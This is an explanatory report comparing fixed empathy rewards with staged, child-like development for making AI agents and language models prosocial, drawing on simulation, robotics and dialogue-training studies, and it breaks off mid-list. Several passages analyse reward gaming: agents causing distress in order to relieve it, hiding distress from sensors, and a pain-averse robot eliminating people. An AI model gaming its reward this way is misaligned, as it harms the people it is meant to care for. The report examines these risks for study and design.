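# Growing empathy in stages or rewarding it directly: two ways to make artificial agents prosocial

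## What is being compared

Artificial empathy is the attempt to build machines that respond to how others are doing and act for their good. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces the work on robots and animated characters back to the early 1990s, and researchers have since taken up a similar aim with software agents in simulated worlds. There are two broad approaches. A designer can reward the agent for others' welfare throughout training, or raise it somewhat as parents raise a child, with simple social reactions first, harder situations later, a caregiver to guide it, and a period in which the early lessons become fixed.

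A household robot is in a kitchen with a two-year-old who has started to cry. Her father has just taken a pair of scissors from her, put them on the counter, and gone to answer the door.

Suppose the robot has a fixed empathy reward, a term in its reward that rises when others appear to be doing better and stays the same throughout training. Its cameras and microphones pick up the girl's wail and wet face, its software turns those signals into a low score for her, and it chooses the action that past training has linked with a rising score. It might sing, fetch the father, or hand back the scissors, which would stop the crying fastest.

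Suppose instead that the robot went through staged development, which is training in a deliberate order where each stage builds on the one before. In its first weeks it learned only to turn towards a cry and slow its own movements. Later it worked beside the father, who gave it easy cases (a dropped toy, a cold bottle), showed when he approved, and stepped back as it improved. Cases like the scissors, where what soothes a child may not protect her, came last, and then its designers made the lessons hard to undo. This robot might also sing or fetch the father. It might hand back the scissors too, if its training went badly or never covered sharp objects.

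Somebody watching from the doorway may see no difference. In the scissors example, how well the girl is doing can differ from her apparent welfare, which is how well she seems to be doing from the signals the robot can read. That gap matters to both designs.

### Reward, policy and value

Both robots learn by reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning by trial and error to get as much of a numerical reward as possible. The learner receives a number after each action and gradually comes to favour the actions that brought high numbers, without anyone telling it which action is right.

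The policy is a rule that takes the situation as the agent perceives it and gives an action, or a probability for each action. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and it defines what is good or bad for the agent. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from a given situation onwards. The agent has to estimate value from experience, and it bases its choices on these estimates, which can be badly wrong.

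The forecast usually counts later rewards for less. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a later chapter of the same textbook, the quantity to maximise is

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount rate) a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward. As γ approaches 1 it becomes farsighted.

How far ahead a robot looks, which the discount factor γ sets, can determine whether it acts kindly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that handing back the scissors earns +5 at once, because the girl stops crying, and −20 four steps later, because she cuts herself. Refusing and comforting her earns −2, then −2 again, then +5 when she settles. With γ = 0.9, handing back the scissors totals 5 − 20 × 0.9⁴, or about −8.1, and comforting her totals about +0.3, so the robot comforts her. With γ = 0.5, the totals are +3.75 and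 −1.75, so the robot makes the dangerous choice and hands back the scissors, even though the rewards are the same.

### The general form of an empathy reward

Most empathy rewards are versions of one formula:

R = R_self + w × (estimated welfare of others)

R_self is the reward the agent earns for itself, such as for charging its battery or finishing a chore. The weight w sets how much the agent values the welfare of others. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a scale on which an agent at 0 ignores others' welfare, an agent at 1 values it as much as its own, and an agent at −1 values harming others as much as its own welfare.

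Published versions look different but mostly reduce to this form. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) uses two weights, α on the agent's own reward and β on the other's. Dividing everything by a positive α leaves the best policy unchanged, so w is β/α. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses a weighted average of value estimates instead of single rewards, set by a "selfishness" parameter between 0 and 1. A selfishness of 1 corresponds to w = 0 and one half to w = 1. As selfishness falls towards 0, the equivalent w grows without limit.

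In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) give each simulated agent a "drive" that grows as its energy strays from a healthy level, and they reward the agent when its drive falls. To make one agent care about its partner, they add half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. Relieving the partner's hunger is then worth half as much to the agent as relieving its own hunger by the same amount. This corresponds to w = 0.5 in the general formula.

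A fixed empathy reward has to rise when others appear to be doing better, which excludes some social rewards. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) writes the agent's objective as its own reward plus a social term of any shape. One shape it tests is inequity aversion, which penalises an agent for being ahead of others and also for being behind them. Inequity aversion falls outside the definition because an agent that is behind can gain by making the leader worse off.

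The formula relies on an estimate because, outside simulations, a programmer cannot simply copy one agent's reward into another's. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, people do not see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. The agents in their study learn a model of their own reward and apply it to what they observe others doing. This can recover the other's reward if all agents have the same reward function. Otherwise, it gives what the observer would have earned in the other's place, which may be a poor guide to how the other is faring. Yoshida and Man's agents instead infer a partner's inner state from its outward expression, using what each has learned about how its own state shows, so in both designs the reward tracks the other's apparent welfare.

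### Contagion, empathy and sympathy

"Empathy" covers several things that can occur without one another. The simplest is emotional contagion, which means catching another's emotional state without knowing that it is theirs or why one has it. The standard example is a newborn who cries because another newborn is crying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* attributes to the infant's inability to distinguish itself properly from others. *Towards Artificial Empathy* (Asada, 2014) describes a mouse that watches another mouse receive electric shocks along with a tone and afterwards freezes at the tone, although it never felt a shock itself.

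Affective empathy means that another's state changes one's own state or reward. Cognitive empathy means knowing another's state, whether or not it affects one's own. Yoshida and Man separated the two. In one condition, the agent could observe its partner's energy level but gained nothing when that level improved. In another, the partner's energy level affected the agent's own drive, but the agent could not observe that level, so it handed over food without knowing when the partner was hungry.

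Sympathy is concern for another that does not require sharing their emotion. A nurse can want a frightened patient to feel safe without being frightened herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes sympathy from personal distress, where someone else's suffering just makes the observer feel bad. Such distress can lead people to help, but it can also lead them to walk away, as *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025), a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology, notes.

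Authors use the word "empathy" differently. The handbook chapter treats contagion and the sharing of feeling as one component, whereas Asada reserves "emotional empathy" for creatures that can tell their own states from another's. Mohamed and colleagues divide empathy into a cognitive part, which estimates how another is doing, and a motivational part, which is the drive to care and help.

In the formula, the estimate of welfare serves as cognitive empathy. The weight turns it into affective empathy only in the limited sense that a number in the agent rises and falls with the other's apparent state, whether or not the machine feels anything. The formula alone also doesn't distinguish sympathy from personal distress. If the welfare term counts only people within range of the robot's sensors, the robot can stop losing reward either by comforting the girl or by moving to the next room.

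### Four choices under two labels

A designer deciding whether to reward empathy directly or grow it in stages faces four choices rather than one, and can make each more or less independently of the others.

One difference is whether the reward stays constant during training. The weight w could start at zero and grow, or the whole social term could start later in training. Mohamed and colleagues leave the social term off at first, while each agent learns the model it will use to judge how others are doing. Their reward is therefore not strictly fixed, though few people would call this growing empathy in stages.

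A designer can also choose the order of an agent's experiences, either sorting situations from easy to hard or shuffling them together. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues for building values into AI models early instead of correcting the models afterwards. It compares this process to bringing up a child whose experiences come "in a curated ordering".

Caregiver scaffolding is help from a more capable partner who simplifies situations, responds to the learner, and withdraws as the learner improves. Asada describes human caregivers doing this when they first help with an infant's actions and later leave more of the control to the infant. An agent can have an attentive caregiver without a syllabus, which is closer to how most families raise children, or follow a strict syllabus without a caregiver.

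Last, the designer decides whether the agent's wants stay open to change. A critical period is a window in learning when experience has effects that later experience cannot fully undo. In value closure, designers stop or restrict further changes to what an agent wants, while it goes on learning facts. *From Model Training to Model Raising* leans toward value closure, since its goal is models that could not function without their built-in values. But a designer could also close the values of an agent trained on a constant reward with shuffled experience.

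Four choices with two settings each give sixteen possible agents. The usual argument compares two of them, one with a constant reward, mixed experience, no caregiver and open values, and one with all four settings reversed. If the second behaves better, nobody can tell which of the four changes was responsible.

An agent raised by a caregiver still needs a reward. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded only for collecting dust could spend ten years with a loving family and learn where dust collects, but not learn to care about the family. Children already have innate drives, which are built-in sources of reward that are not themselves learned. In *Social drives 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes the human brain as having a reward function in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other innate drives also contribute. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like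 social drives*, he writes that it is still an unsolved problem what code would give a machine good prosocial motivations.

An agent with a fixed reward can also have a curriculum. Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to state what they want done and to put advice about how to do it elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. An early stage of training can supply these. What the robot learned from dropped toys becomes its starting policy for the scissors, and the reward need not change.

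A fair test of what staging adds would compare two agents that end with the same reward and have had the same total experience. One could record everything that happened to the raised robot, shuffle the episodes, and train a second robot on the shuffled record with the final reward in place from the start. If the two still differ, training is path dependent, meaning that the result depends on the order of experience and not only on its total content and the final reward. In the textbook's ideal case they would not differ, because an agent that follows one policy, keeps an average of the rewards that followed each situation, and meets every situation an unlimited number of times arrives at correct value estimates in any order. Real agents have limited experience, and what they learn about one situation affects their estimates of others, so experiments are needed to find out what staging adds.

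Those experiments are harder to run on robots than on systems that learn from a stored dataset. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what happens to it next, and a good caregiver responds to what that learner just did. Shuffling the record removes both dependencies. Letting the second robot act for itself restores them, but then its experience differs from the first robot's.

### What staging is supposed to improve

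This report compares the two approaches on robustness and generality. Robustness means that prosocial behaviour survives further training, pressure and temptation. For example, a robust robot would still refuse to hand a girl scissors after a month of retraining on housework, when she screams at it, and when giving in would earn it more reward. Generality means that the behaviour extends to new beings and situations, such as a visiting grandfather who hides his pain or the neighbour's dog. A robot could have one property without the other. It could be reliably considerate to one child but indifferent to everyone else, or considerate to everyone only until its next software update.

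Human empathy has trouble with both generality and robustness. *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* describes an experiment in which people offered the same amount towards a drug to save one child as towards a drug to save eight. When the single child had a name, an age and a photograph, donations for that child rose dramatically. Concern that depends on such details does not generalise well. Empathy can also fail under fairly ordinary pressure, as when competition makes people take pleasure in a rival's pain. Asada criticises robots whose designers specify how they should show empathy, because such abilities seem hard to extend beyond the contexts the designer had in mind. Robustness also has a drawback, because a disposition that withstands temptation may also withstand correction, which is welcome only if the disposition was right in the first place.

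There are three positions on how to get these properties. Supporters of a fixed empathy reward, who can cite working simulations, hold that a constant reward term for others' apparent welfare and enough varied experience are sufficient, without any upbringing. Supporters of staged development, which has its own research programme in robotics, hold that the order of experience, a caregiver and a critical period produce a sturdier and broader concern for others than the reward alone can. Supporters of the compact-generator hypothesis hold that complex human values grow from a few innate drives plus general learning, which would make the choice of drives matter more than any planned sequence of stages.

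## The case for a fixed empathy reward

The main attraction of a fixed empathy reward is that a designer can write it down as a one-line formula, and anyone can read off the weight w that the agent puts on others' welfare. A sceptic can check whether the social term produces the agent's helping by running an ablation, which means setting w to zero and retraining the agent to see if the helping disappears. Two teams can also compare their robots by comparing weights, as long as they measure welfare on the same scale.

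All of this is harder with a robot whose kindness came from two years with a particular family. Its designers could keep a record of those years, but they could not use it to look up how much the robot values a child's comfort relative to a clean floor. Repeating the upbringing with one thing changed would take two more years.

When an agent with a written reward behaves badly, its designers can check whether the reward favoured that behaviour. This check does not show what the agent actually learned, which may differ from what they meant to teach it.

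A fixed empathy reward produces helping in small simulated worlds. Yoshida and Man's coupling experiments show this most clearly.

### The food-sharing world

Brown capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will sometimes share food when only one of them can reach it. Yoshida and Man built a minimal simulation of this. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, cannot act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, High energy drops to Low with probability 0.1, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. The Possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

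In this world the Possessor's drive is D = −ln P*(state), where P* is the desirability of a state, set at 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. A fed agent therefore has a drive of 0.05 and a hungry one a drive of 3.00. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next,

r = β(D_t − D_t+1)

where β is a scaling constant, so a rise in drive costs the agent reward. To couple the Possessor to the Partner, the experimenters replace its drive with

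D = D_possessor + w·D_partner

with w = 0.5. They ran four conditions, which differ in whether the Possessor can see the Partner's energy and whether the Partner's drive counts in its own, and trained 20 agents in each.

| Condition | Sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Almost never passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Almost never passes food |
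| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, hungry Partner or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food selectively, when the Partner is hungry |

Episodes could last up to 2,000 steps. Only the coupled agents, in the affective and full conditions, learned to keep both animals alive for long. Seeing the Partner's hunger made no difference by itself, but it made sharing more precise when that hunger also counted in the Possessor's drive.

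The uncoupled agents had no incentive to share food, which helps explain why they failed to. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Yoshida and Man mapped every transition between states and found that eating is always best for a Possessor whose reward depends only on its own energy. Passing food puts it at risk of hunger and brings it no benefit. Feeding the Partner can keep the episode from ending, but that gives the Possessor no incentive either. It is rewarded only when its drive falls, and once it is fed its drive can fall no further, so it loses no reward when the episode ends.

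The negative result in the cognitive condition follows from the rules of the world, because knowing that another agent is hungry cannot change an agent's best policy if its reward never depends on that hunger. The positive result is more useful to supporters of a fixed reward. When half of the Partner's drive counted as the Possessor's own, the Possessor learned to share by trial and error within 25,000 training steps, without being shown how or rewarded for the act of passing food.

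### One step by hand

The simplified calculation below, which can be done by hand, shows why coupled agents share. It sets β to 1 and leaves out everything after the next step.

Being hungry rather than fed raises an agent's drive by 3.00 − 0.05, or about 2.94 units. Suppose the Possessor is fed and the Partner is hungry. If the Possessor eats, nothing changes and its reward is 0. If it passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry, which lowers its reward by 0.1 × 2.94, or about 0.29, on average. The Partner's drive falls by 2.94, which adds 1.47 to the Possessor's reward at w = 0.5. Passing therefore earns about 1.18 more than eating. For any w, passing adds w × 2.94 and subtracts 0.29 on average, so it earns more than eating once w exceeds 0.1.

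The same arithmetic covers the other situations.

| Possessor | Partner | Reward for EAT | Reward for PASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed | Hungry | 0 | +1.18 |
| Fed | Fed | −0.15 | −0.29 |
| Hungry | Hungry | +2.94 | +1.47 |
| Hungry | Fed | +2.80 | 0 |

At w = 0.5, the Possessor should pass food only when it is fed and the Partner is not. When both are hungry, it should eat first and share afterwards. A w above 1 would reverse that order.

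This also explains the indiscriminate sharing in the affective condition. A Possessor that cannot see the Partner has to guess whether it is hungry. Given the figures in the table, passing food is the better choice whenever the chance that the Partner is hungry exceeds about 11%, and a Partner that has gone two steps without food has a 19% chance of being hungry. The Possessor should therefore pass food often, and much of it will go to a Partner that did not need it.

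### Causing distress in order to relieve it

If an agent earns reward by relieving distress, one obvious worry is that it will cause some distress first. Under Yoshida and Man's reward this earns nothing. Suppose the Partner goes from fed to hungry and back to fed. At w = 0.5 the Possessor loses 1.47 when the hunger begins and gains 1.47 when it ends. The same holds for any sequence of ups and downs, because the drives in the middle cancel:

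(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Only the first and last drives are left. Discounting turns the zero into a small loss because the harm comes before the relief. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Yoshida and Man used, relief ten steps later is worth 1.33, and the agent is 0.14 worse off than if it had left the Partner alone.

If a designer rewards only relief and adds no penalty when the Partner's drive rises, each round of hunger and feeding yields a reward of 1.47. Feeding the Partner before it gets hungry yields nothing, so the agent does best by repeatedly letting the Partner go hungry and then feeding it. A household robot with such a reward could collect it by repeatedly taking a toddler's toy and giving it back.

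The cancellation applies to the drive as the agent measures it, so an agent that could hide distress from its sensors without ending it would still gain reward. That problem has to be handled separately. But supporters like this approach because it lets designers spot some flaws in the formula before anyone builds a robot, as with the relief-only reward.

### Moving around

Yoshida and Man then tested whether the result holds in worlds where helping takes more than one action. In the grid world, the Possessor moves along a row of five positions, with food at the right end and the Partner trapped at the left. To help, the Possessor must pick up food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a continuous number with an ideal level of 0. Each step uses 0.003 energy and a meal restores 0.1. A round trip to deliver food takes ten steps and uses 0.03 of each agent's energy, so one Possessor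 can sustain both agents. A Partner that starts at 0 and never eats reaches −1 after about 333 steps, which ends the episode.

The drive in this world is the square of the energy level, so the Possessor earns more for feeding a hungrier Partner, without a separate rule for helping the neediest first. With the experimenters' values of β = 100 and w = 0.5, feeding a Partner whose energy is −0.5 earns the Possessor 4.5. Feeding one at −0.1 earns 0.5, and feeding one already at 0 loses 0.5, because overfeeding also moves the Partner away from its ideal level.

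In the two-dimensional world, both agents roam an open field, and either can collect, eat or hand over food. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move and depends on the other for rescue. While both agents can move, each also has a 0.0005 chance per step of an accident that drops its energy straight to −0.7.

In both worlds, agents helped only when they were coupled. Seeing the other's energy did not make uncoupled agents help, and their episodes stayed short. In one sequence from the field, a coupled agent collects a pellet, returns to its immobilised partner and feeds it until it can move again. When the coupled Possessor in the grid could not see the Partner's energy, it still seemed to deliver food, but at many different energy levels, so the Partner's drive varied widely.

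In the field, accidents happen only while both agents can move, so an agent whose partner is immobile is safe from them. This weakens the selfish reason an agent might otherwise have to rescue its partner, which is to keep a potential rescuer. The experiment therefore does not test whether self-interest and repeated contact could produce helping in a world that rewarded it. The amount of training also rose from 25,000 steps in the food-sharing world to 1 million in the grid and 20 million in the field, which is still very simple compared with a kitchen.

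### Removing the coupling

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the food-sharing and grid experiments around a controller simple enough to analyze part by part. The controller does not learn. It simulates each possible course of action and picks the one with the best predicted effect on its own internal state. In the coupled agent, the partner's distress feeds into that state with a constant weight. In the corridor version of the task, the uncoupled agent fetches food, eats it and idles while its partner declines. The coupled agent carries the food across and hands it over at step nine. It ends with less energy than the uncoupled agent (0.605 against 0.745), but its partner ends with more (0.27 against 0.02).

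Sanyal then damaged the controller in specific ways. Cutting the coupling stopped helping, even with the planner and the available actions intact. Feeding the coupling a false reading of the partner's energy also stopped it. A sham operation that changed nothing did not. An equally clean test is hard to imagine for an agent whose concern for others depends on everything it learned in childhood.

As Sanyal acknowledges, information about the partner could influence the controller's choices only through the coupling, so observation alone was bound to fail. The more informative finding is that when Sanyal made living and moving more draining and changed the value of food, no weight up to 1.0 led to a rescue in the time available. Such conditions can prevent an agent from helping even when it values its partner as much as itself.

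### Choosing the weight

The formula doesn't specify w, and a weight that makes an agent generous in one environment can leave it selfish in another. In the one-step calculation above, sharing began at w = 0.1. Sanyal's agent switched from eating to sharing at about 0.91 in a one-step task with different starting energies, and in the corridor it helped at 0.25, the smallest positive weight tested. A designer can find the threshold by experiment in a small simulation, but a household robot will meet situations that nobody simulated.

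Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate the weight from human data instead. They used public data from 40 volunteers who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for themselves alone and sometimes for a partner too, and rated their happiness along the way. The guilt weight measures how much more the volunteers' happiness dropped when a partner did badly because of the volunteer's choice rather than the partner's own. Mehta and Shah estimated this weight at 1.118 and used it to penalize simulated agents for risky choices that left a partner short. The agents then chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human rate of 48.4%. With a weight of 1, they chose it 39.8% of the time, and with 0.5, only 15.0%.

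The idea is good, but the estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error is 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are compatible with a guilt weight of zero or of ten. Mehta and Shah also trained each version with a single random seed, which makes the gap between 1 and 1.118 hard to interpret. The more reliable lesson, from the steep change between 0.5 and 1, is probably that behaviour can depend heavily on a number that designers mostly pick by hand.

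### Partners who cheat

The Partner in the food-sharing world cannot take advantage of the Possessor, because it cannot act. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) tests a constant empathy weight in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player can gain by cheating. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents plan instead of learning from reward, and they score each action as (1 − λ) times their own expected payoff plus λ times their partner's. In the general formula, w is λ/(1 − λ).

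Agents that carefully predicted their partners but had λ = 0 never achieved mutual cooperation when paired with each other. With the same prediction method and λ = 0.6, pairs cooperated in 95% of rounds. This repeats Yoshida and Man's result in a setting where both agents can act.

But when the agent with λ = 0.6 met a selfish one, it kept cooperating while its partner defected, and it earned 4.99 less per round than its partner, where the largest possible gap is 5. With the empathy reward, if the partner cooperates, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5(1 − λ), so cooperation is better above λ = 0.4. If the partner defects, cooperating scores 5λ and defecting scores 1, so cooperation is better above λ = 0.2. An agent with λ above 0.4 therefore scores higher by cooperating whatever its partner does. At λ = 0.6, it scores as much from cooperating with a defector (0.6 × 5 = 3) as from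 mutual cooperation. Better prediction would not have helped, because the agent could predict the defection and still scored higher by cooperating.

This is a serious problem for any agent with a constant, unconditional concern for others. A supporter can reply that combining a lower weight with foresight partly solves it. At λ = 0.3, against a partner that copies the agent's last move, Albarracin and colleagues raised cooperation from 47% to 95% by letting the agent plan two moves ahead instead of one. That agent can cooperate partly out of self-interest, which also gives it a reason to stop. A supporter can also propose a more sophisticated social term, such as one that also penalises unfair outcomes, and keep that term constant.

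### Without access to the other's reward

Researchers gave learning agents constant social rewards well before the coupling experiments. Bussmann and colleagues' selfishness parameter dates from 2019. The two weights in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* come from social value orientation, social psychologists' measure of how people weigh their own payoff against another's. Mohamed and colleagues also describe Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents, which add others' rewards to their own. Such designs usually need the simulation to give each agent the others' rewards, just as Yoshida and Man's first experiments gave the Possessor the Partner's true energy level.

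Mohamed and colleagues' agents don't need such access because they judge others' outcomes with a model of their own reward. One test was a game called Escape Room. In the five-agent version, three agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, to open a door, and each agent at the door then gets 10. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Selfish learners never pull the lever and earn 0. Agents that put a constant weight on the others' average outcome reached 17 using only their own estimates of that outcome. (The weight changes the learning update rather than the reward, so this method is closely related to a fixed empathy reward but not identical.) In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples uneaten so that more can grow, agents using the same method earned twice the selfish agents' total.

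Rewarding agents for the others' average outcome does not determine how they divide the work of cooperation. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents clean a river, which earns them no reward. The most productive agents had direct access to the others' rewards and put a constant weight on the average. Together they gathered about 1,530 apples, but the two that earned least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. Agents with a constant penalty for inequality and some ability to look ahead gathered about 12% fewer apples, but shared both the cleaning and the apples almost equally. Designers of a social reward therefore have to decide what they mean by others doing well, because a single number for the group may hide such inequality.

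### From food to conversation

The worlds so far are tiny, but the method has also worked on language models. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to comfort simulated users. A second language model plays each user, who has a personality, a problem and a hidden aim, and updates the user's mood score from 0 to 100 after every reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. There is almost no R_self, only a rule about the format of replies.

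On a benchmark of emotional support, the best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, and the share of conversations that ended badly fell from 76% to 9%. Its score for everyday chat also rose, from 37.8 to 62.1, although the training scenarios were about emotional support, and its score on a mathematics test barely changed. This is some evidence that training with a fixed reward can generalize. The evidence is weakened because the same language model played the users in training and in the main tests, so the trained model may have partly learned what gets good responses from that simulator.

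*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Yoshida and Man's formula. It tracks a user's unmet emotional needs as a distance from zero and rewards each reply for how much it shortens that distance, which is drive reduction. This worked better than rewarding the distance itself, which can give too much reward to a poor reply when the user already feels fine and too little to a good reply when the user is still miserable. Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with three different judges of the user's state, and the average scores on their main benchmark differed by at most 2.7 points.

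Some researchers object that a fixed reward is a poor match for people whose needs change, but this objection applies more to rewards for particular behaviours than to rewards for how the user is doing. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a user who first needs reassurance, then understanding and later practical advice. If an agent is rewarded for a fixed list of behaviours, such as expressing sympathy, it will still be rewarded for sympathy after the user wants a plan. A constant reward for the user's mood can favour sympathy on the first turn and advice on the sixth.

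A stronger challenge comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues kept the reward the same but trained models with a more demanding and reserved simulated user. These models did worse than those trained with the ordinary user, even when tested against the demanding one, where the better version scored 44.7, compared with 59.6 after ordinary training. The harder user may have given a model early in training too little feedback to learn from.

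Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*. They kept the reward and the simulated user's underlying model fixed and gave two versions of a language model the same number of practice conversations. One version practised evenly with all types of user, from the trusting to the sceptical, while the other practised more with the types it was helping about half the time at that point in training. The evenly trained version rose from 53.87 to 72.01 on the benchmark, and the version with adaptive practice reached 79.24.

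About 70% of the total improvement therefore came without tailoring the practice, which supports the case for a fixed reward. The rest depended on giving the model suitable users at suitable times. Wei and colleagues don't recommend a fixed progression from easy to hard, because a user who is too difficult for a model at one point may have nothing to teach it soon afterward. Their adaptive schedule changed both when and how often the model met each type of user, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. But with the same reward and the same amount of practice, the model trained on the adaptive schedule became noticeably better at comforting people than the one trained without it.

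## The case for raising an agent in stages

A language model learned to comfort people better when its practice partners suited its current ability, as supporters of staged development would expect. They go further and claim that the order of an agent's lessons affects what it ends up caring about as well as how quickly it learns.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of writing an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would make it easy to program. He guessed that teaching it would take about as much work as bringing up a human child. Drechsler and Plump (2026) point out in *Formal Raising* that Turing saw reward and punishment as only part of this education, and that he expected the teacher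 might not fully understand what was happening inside the machine.

Several researchers who took up Turing's idea of teaching a machine as one would a child want it to become kind as well as intelligent. They tend to think that the machine needs more built in before the teaching starts than Turing proposed.

### From banging objects to pretend play

Asada applies the idea to empathy under the name "affective developmental robotics". He criticizes robots with designer-specified empathy, including two from Japanese projects he admires. The humanoid WE-4RII has very rich facial expressions. WAMOEBA has emotions that depend on self-preservation and simulated hormones, so if nothing disturbs it, its best action is to sleep and save energy. But the designers specified almost everything these robots did, which left them little room to learn to share a person's emotional state. A robot whose only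 rule is to look sad when it sees a sad face can't respond to a girl crying into a cushion, because her face is hidden.

In Asada's alternative, empathy grows as the agent learns to tell itself apart from others. He describes three stages, all built on synchronisation, which means matching one's own rhythm to something else's.

An infant starts by synchronising with objects. It hits, knocks and reaches for things, and learns to predict and adjust the rhythm. When the match is perfect, the infant's rhythm and the object's rise and fall together. This gives the infant a first, basic sense of itself, but it has no concept of another person yet, even if a caregiver is involved.

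Turn-taking with a caregiver comes next, as in throwing and catching a ball. The infant first treats the caregiver's actions as its own, partly because its senses are too immature to separate them. As the caregiver helps less, the infant comes to see those actions as someone else's. Their rhythms are now half a cycle apart, with one acting while the other waits, so the infant has to learn to hold back.

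Later, the child learns to leave one partner and join another, switch from giving to taking, and pretend to eat food that isn't there. All of these require active control over what it synchronises with.

Asada thinks empathy develops in parallel with an agent's other abilities. An agent that can only synchronise with others is capable only of emotional contagion. Learning to tell itself apart from others makes empathy possible, and learning to restrain its own response makes sympathy possible. At the first stage, a household robot would go into a distress state when a girl cried. At the second, it would register that the distress was hers, and at the third, it could stay calm enough to move a pair of scissors out of her reach.

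The general formula for an empathy reward does not distinguish sympathy from personal distress. Asada suggests that the difference is the ability to inhibit a shared emotion, which an agent might develop by learning to wait its turn.

The most ambitious part of Asada's model is the idea that the mechanisms for inhibition and switching are "not added but expected to emerge from previous stages". He acknowledges that nobody has a computational model that explains the whole process. The closest he describes is a model of robot vision he built with Nagai and Kawai. The robot starts with blurry vision, so its own movements and other people's look the same, and it links both to the same motor commands. As its vision sharpens, it learns to tell the movements apart but keeps the early links, which allow it to imitate people. A robot with sharp vision from the start might never have formed those links.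 Although this is a model of imitation rather than empathy, it gives a specific reason why the order of development could matter.

### A robot that learned from baby talk

*The MEI Robot* (Lim and Okuno, 2014) introduced a robot that learned about emotion from motherese, the exaggerated speech adults use with infants. Lim explains the method in Robohub's *Robots grow up* (2016). The robot was "flourishing" when its battery and motors were working and its temperature was normal. It was in "distress" when, for example, its battery was low, a motor was hot, or loud noise overloaded its microphones. Human caregivers spoke to it much as parents speak to a baby, happily when it was flourishing and in a soft, sorrowful voice when it was in distress. The robot learned to associate these voices with its bodily states. Lim and Yalçin describe a central component, modelled on the insula, that stores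 these associations. The insula is a brain region that some neuroscientists believe turns bodily states into feelings.

After these sessions, the robot linked unfamiliar happy voices with flourishing 90% of the time and unfamiliar sad voices with distress 84% of the time. Its emotion recognition also generalised to adult voices, although it had learned only from baby talk. The 2014 version could handle emotion in gestures and walking styles after learning only from voices.

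How caregivers responded to the robot's distress also affected how it later expressed that distress. If they comforted the robot, it later used a slow voice and slow movements, much like sadness. If they scolded it, it expressed distress in an intense, aggressive way that people would read as anger.

These results concern recognising and expressing emotion, and a robot can do both without helping anyone. The robot links a sad voice to its own distress, which puts it near the contagion end of Asada's path. Lim and Yalçin call this "a basic version" and think that fuller emotional development would need much more learning, starting with low-level feelings.

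They also want robots to develop for the sake of authenticity. A theme-park castle is more convincing if its builders used eighteenth-century methods, and a robot's empathy may seem more genuine if it arose the way human empathy does. Authenticity has little bearing on robustness or generality, since human empathy often lacks both. Developing empathy this way may even create a new danger. Lim and Yalçin worry that a robot driven to reduce its own pain could try to eliminate the sources of that pain, possibly including the people who wanted its empathy.

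A robot can start from a saved copy of another robot, so one careful upbringing could serve thousands of them. That makes two years with a family easier to justify. Researchers could also save a robot halfway through its upbringing and raise the copies differently, which is impossible with children.

### Bringing up general AI

Recent proposals extend the idea from robots to AI in general. They all criticise the current practice of building a capable model first and then training it to behave well. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) compares this to civilising an adult who grew up among wolves. But the proposals differ a good deal on what a better upbringing would involve.

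*From Model Training to Model Raising* would change the text that a language model learns from. Developers usually start by training a model to predict the next word in a huge, shuffled collection of text. The proposal has five ingredients:

- A single "I" would perceive everything, so that *Moby Dick* opens with a remark that I am reading it today.
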